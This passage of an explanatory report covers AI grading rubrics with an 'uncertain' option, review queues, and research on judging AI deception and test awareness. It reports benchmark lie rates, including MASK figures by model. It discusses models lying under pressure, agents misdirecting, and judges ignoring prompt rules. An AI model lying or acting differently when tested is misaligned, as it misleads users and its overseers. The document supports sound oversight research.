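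A third vote on a yes-or-no question always breaks a tie, so the 92% shows that the cases were settled, not that the answers were right. The best person to settle a case depends on why the first grader was unsure:

| Reason for doubt | Where to send the case |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Someone, or a system, that can look it up |
| Ambiguous criterion | Whoever wrote the rule |
| Lack of skill | An expert in the subject |
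| Conflicting evidence | A grader who may record the conflict as the final answer |

A more capable grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines cases where the criteria favor different winners and the rubric doesn't say which criterion matters more. AI judges picked a winner anyway, and those that don't reason before answering used majority rules that weren't in the rubric. Better reasoning helped judges apply a rule but couldn't supply a missing trade-off. A second judge may agree with the first on such a case only because both made the same unstated choice about which criterion matters more.

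*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* makes a related argument about research coding, in which people or models sort data into categories. Researchers learn from borderline cases that a category needs a better definition. A forced verdict hides these cases, and so does a review process that settles each one without telling the person who maintains the rubric.

Asking AI judges a short extra question may also identify cases for review that they didn't mark "uncertain". In *Cherry-pick Override*, four AI judges took a side on 21% to 48% of claims labeled "conflicting", although the prompt forbade this and gave three examples of the "conflicting" label. When the researchers asked in a separate request whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the judges said it did for about two-thirds of the claims they had got wrong. They said the same for less than 12% of the claims on which they had correctly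 taken a side.

### Rubrics for dishonesty and awareness of testing

Many rubrics for judging whether a model has committed misconduct have only two verdicts and resolve doubt in the model's favor. In *DecepEval* (2026), an AI judge calls an agent's behavior deceptive only if it meets all five listed conditions, and otherwise calls it honest. Truthful reports of failure or unfinished work count as honest. *AgentDecept* (2026) requires a specific misleading event that the record of the agent's work can establish, so a failed task or a broken policy isn't enough.

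These rules guard against false accusations, but a "not deceptive" verdict can then mean either that the model was honest or that the judge had some doubt. Doubt also grows with the number of conditions, so a judge that is 90% sure of each of five independent conditions should be only 59% sure that all five hold. Under the costs in the earlier example, that case should go to review, but with only two verdicts the judge has to call it honest or deceptive.

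*Trilemma* (2026) uses two stages. One judge labels what an agent did as "false claim", "misdirection" or "no deception". If the label is either of the first two, another judge checks whether the agent acknowledged the deception in its written reasoning. Unacknowledged misdirection becomes "no deception", but a false claim keeps its label, with a note on whether the agent acknowledged it. The second stage can therefore only reduce the number of adverse verdicts. Publishing the counts from both stages would show the size of that reduction.

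Researchers also grade whether a model shows signs of knowing that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has the judge answer "yes" or "no", with rules for tentative suspicions. If the model considers that it might be in a test but then settles on an explanation incompatible with a test, the judge answers "no". Such a rule can replace an "unclear" option when researchers can foresee the borderline cases.

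*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) instead uses a scale from 1 to 10, which lets judges record weak signs. The researchers compared the AI judges' scores with one author's ratings of 65 transcripts. That author could see the judges' verdicts and reasons, which may have increased agreement. The pool included only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, so the comparison couldn't find cases that all the judges had missed.

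### An honesty test with a middle category

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report a third category besides honest answers and lies. They pressure a model to make a false statement, then ask it about the same fact in neutral conditions. If the two answers contradict each other, they count the result as a lie. If the model evades the question under pressure, or gives inconsistent answers in neutral conditions, they put the result in the third category.

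The published lie rate keeps these cases in the total, which has the same effect on the rate as counting them as passes. Leaving them out gives a very different picture of some models from early 2025 and before:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lie rate without "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% |
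| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest published lie rate of the models tested, but it was honest in only 14% of cases. This very small model got few of the facts right, and a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't consistently hold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have similar published lie rates, but among the cases where each model took a clear position, Llama 3.1 405B lied much more often.

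Which rate to use depends on the purpose. A developer should keep all cases in the total to find out how often users would receive a lie, but leave out the middle group to compare how honest models are when they take a position. Ren and colleagues also ran their analysis without the cases where models had no belief, and still found that larger models were less honest, though the relationship was weaker.

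The middle category here records that a model dodged the question, and a judge can be certain of that. To record the judge's doubt as well, a test would need a separate option for responses the judge couldn't classify.

A non-exhaustive search of research published up to December 2026 found no experiment that ran one of these oversight rubrics both with and without an "unclear" verdict. Nobody can therefore say from published results how much the option would change how often graders find dishonesty, harmful compliance or awareness of testing. Developers can find out for their own rubric by grading the same outputs with both versions.

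### When the review queue overflows

In the hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs, 250 go to review. If the developer produces such a batch every working day and reviewers can handle only 200 cases a day, the backlog grows by 50 cases a day. After 20 working days, it contains 1,000 cases, or five days of work. The number of reviews each day may look normal throughout, so the developer should also track the age of the oldest case.

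The cost rule can help decide which cases to review when there isn't time for all of them. A review is most valuable where a forced choice would be most costly:

| Chance of a violation | Expected cost of the best forced choice | Saved by a review costing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 8 | 6 |
| 40% | 6 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 |

The most urgent cases are therefore those with around a 20% chance of a violation, not 50%, because missing a violation is four times as bad as a wrong flag. With 200 reviews a day, the team should review all 100 outputs at 40% and 100 of the 150 at 10%. A forced choice would clear the remaining 50, and clearing them openly is better than leaving them in a queue nobody will finish. If those 50 are picked at random, the developer can use the 100 reviewed outputs at 10% to estimate how many violations got through.

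### When uncertain cases become passes

Developers can clear uncertain outputs without deciding to. A script that blocks outputs labeled "violates" and releases everything else will release the uncertain ones too. A queue that automatically closes cases after a week, or a reviewer who clears everything to keep up, has the same effect.

Developers can detect this by tracking what happens to each uncertain case. The number of cases sent to review should equal the number reviewers have decided plus the number still waiting. Any difference means something other than a reviewer closed some of the cases. In the example, reviewers find violations in 55 of 250 cases, or 22%. If the system automatically cleared 50 random uncertain cases each day, about 11 violations would get through daily.

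The developer can check the reviewers by including known violations in the queue. If the reviewers clear many of these, the developer is in effect treating "uncertain" as "cleared".

### When graders avoid hard findings

Graders may choose "uncertain" to avoid making an accusation, even when they have little doubt. Review results are better evidence of this than a fall in outright flags, which the cost rule predicts anyway. In the example, graders should send an output to review only if its chance of being a violation is between 5% and 80%. If 90% of a grader's uncertain cases turn out to be violations, the grader should have flagged many of them outright, and if only 2% do, the grader should have cleared many of them.

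Testing graders on outputs with known answers is a more direct way to check for this, as it is for other overuse of the option. A grader who marks many clear violations "uncertain", but rarely does so for clearly acceptable outputs, is probably avoiding harsh verdicts rather than all decisions.

An AI judge may never answer "uncertain", which leaves the review queue empty. Its mistakes then go unnoticed unless people also check a random sample of its firm verdicts.

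Automatic warnings can help people decide when to check a judge's labels. *Transect* (2026), a tool for labeling long records of agents' work, runs a judge several times and warns if the votes agree less than 80% or more than 95% of the time. Low agreement suggests that the judge is guessing. Very high agreement can be harmless, but it can also occur because the judge gives every case the same label. The tool also warns if a verification step changes at least 20% of the labels. According to its documentation, passing such checks doesn't establish that the labels are correct.
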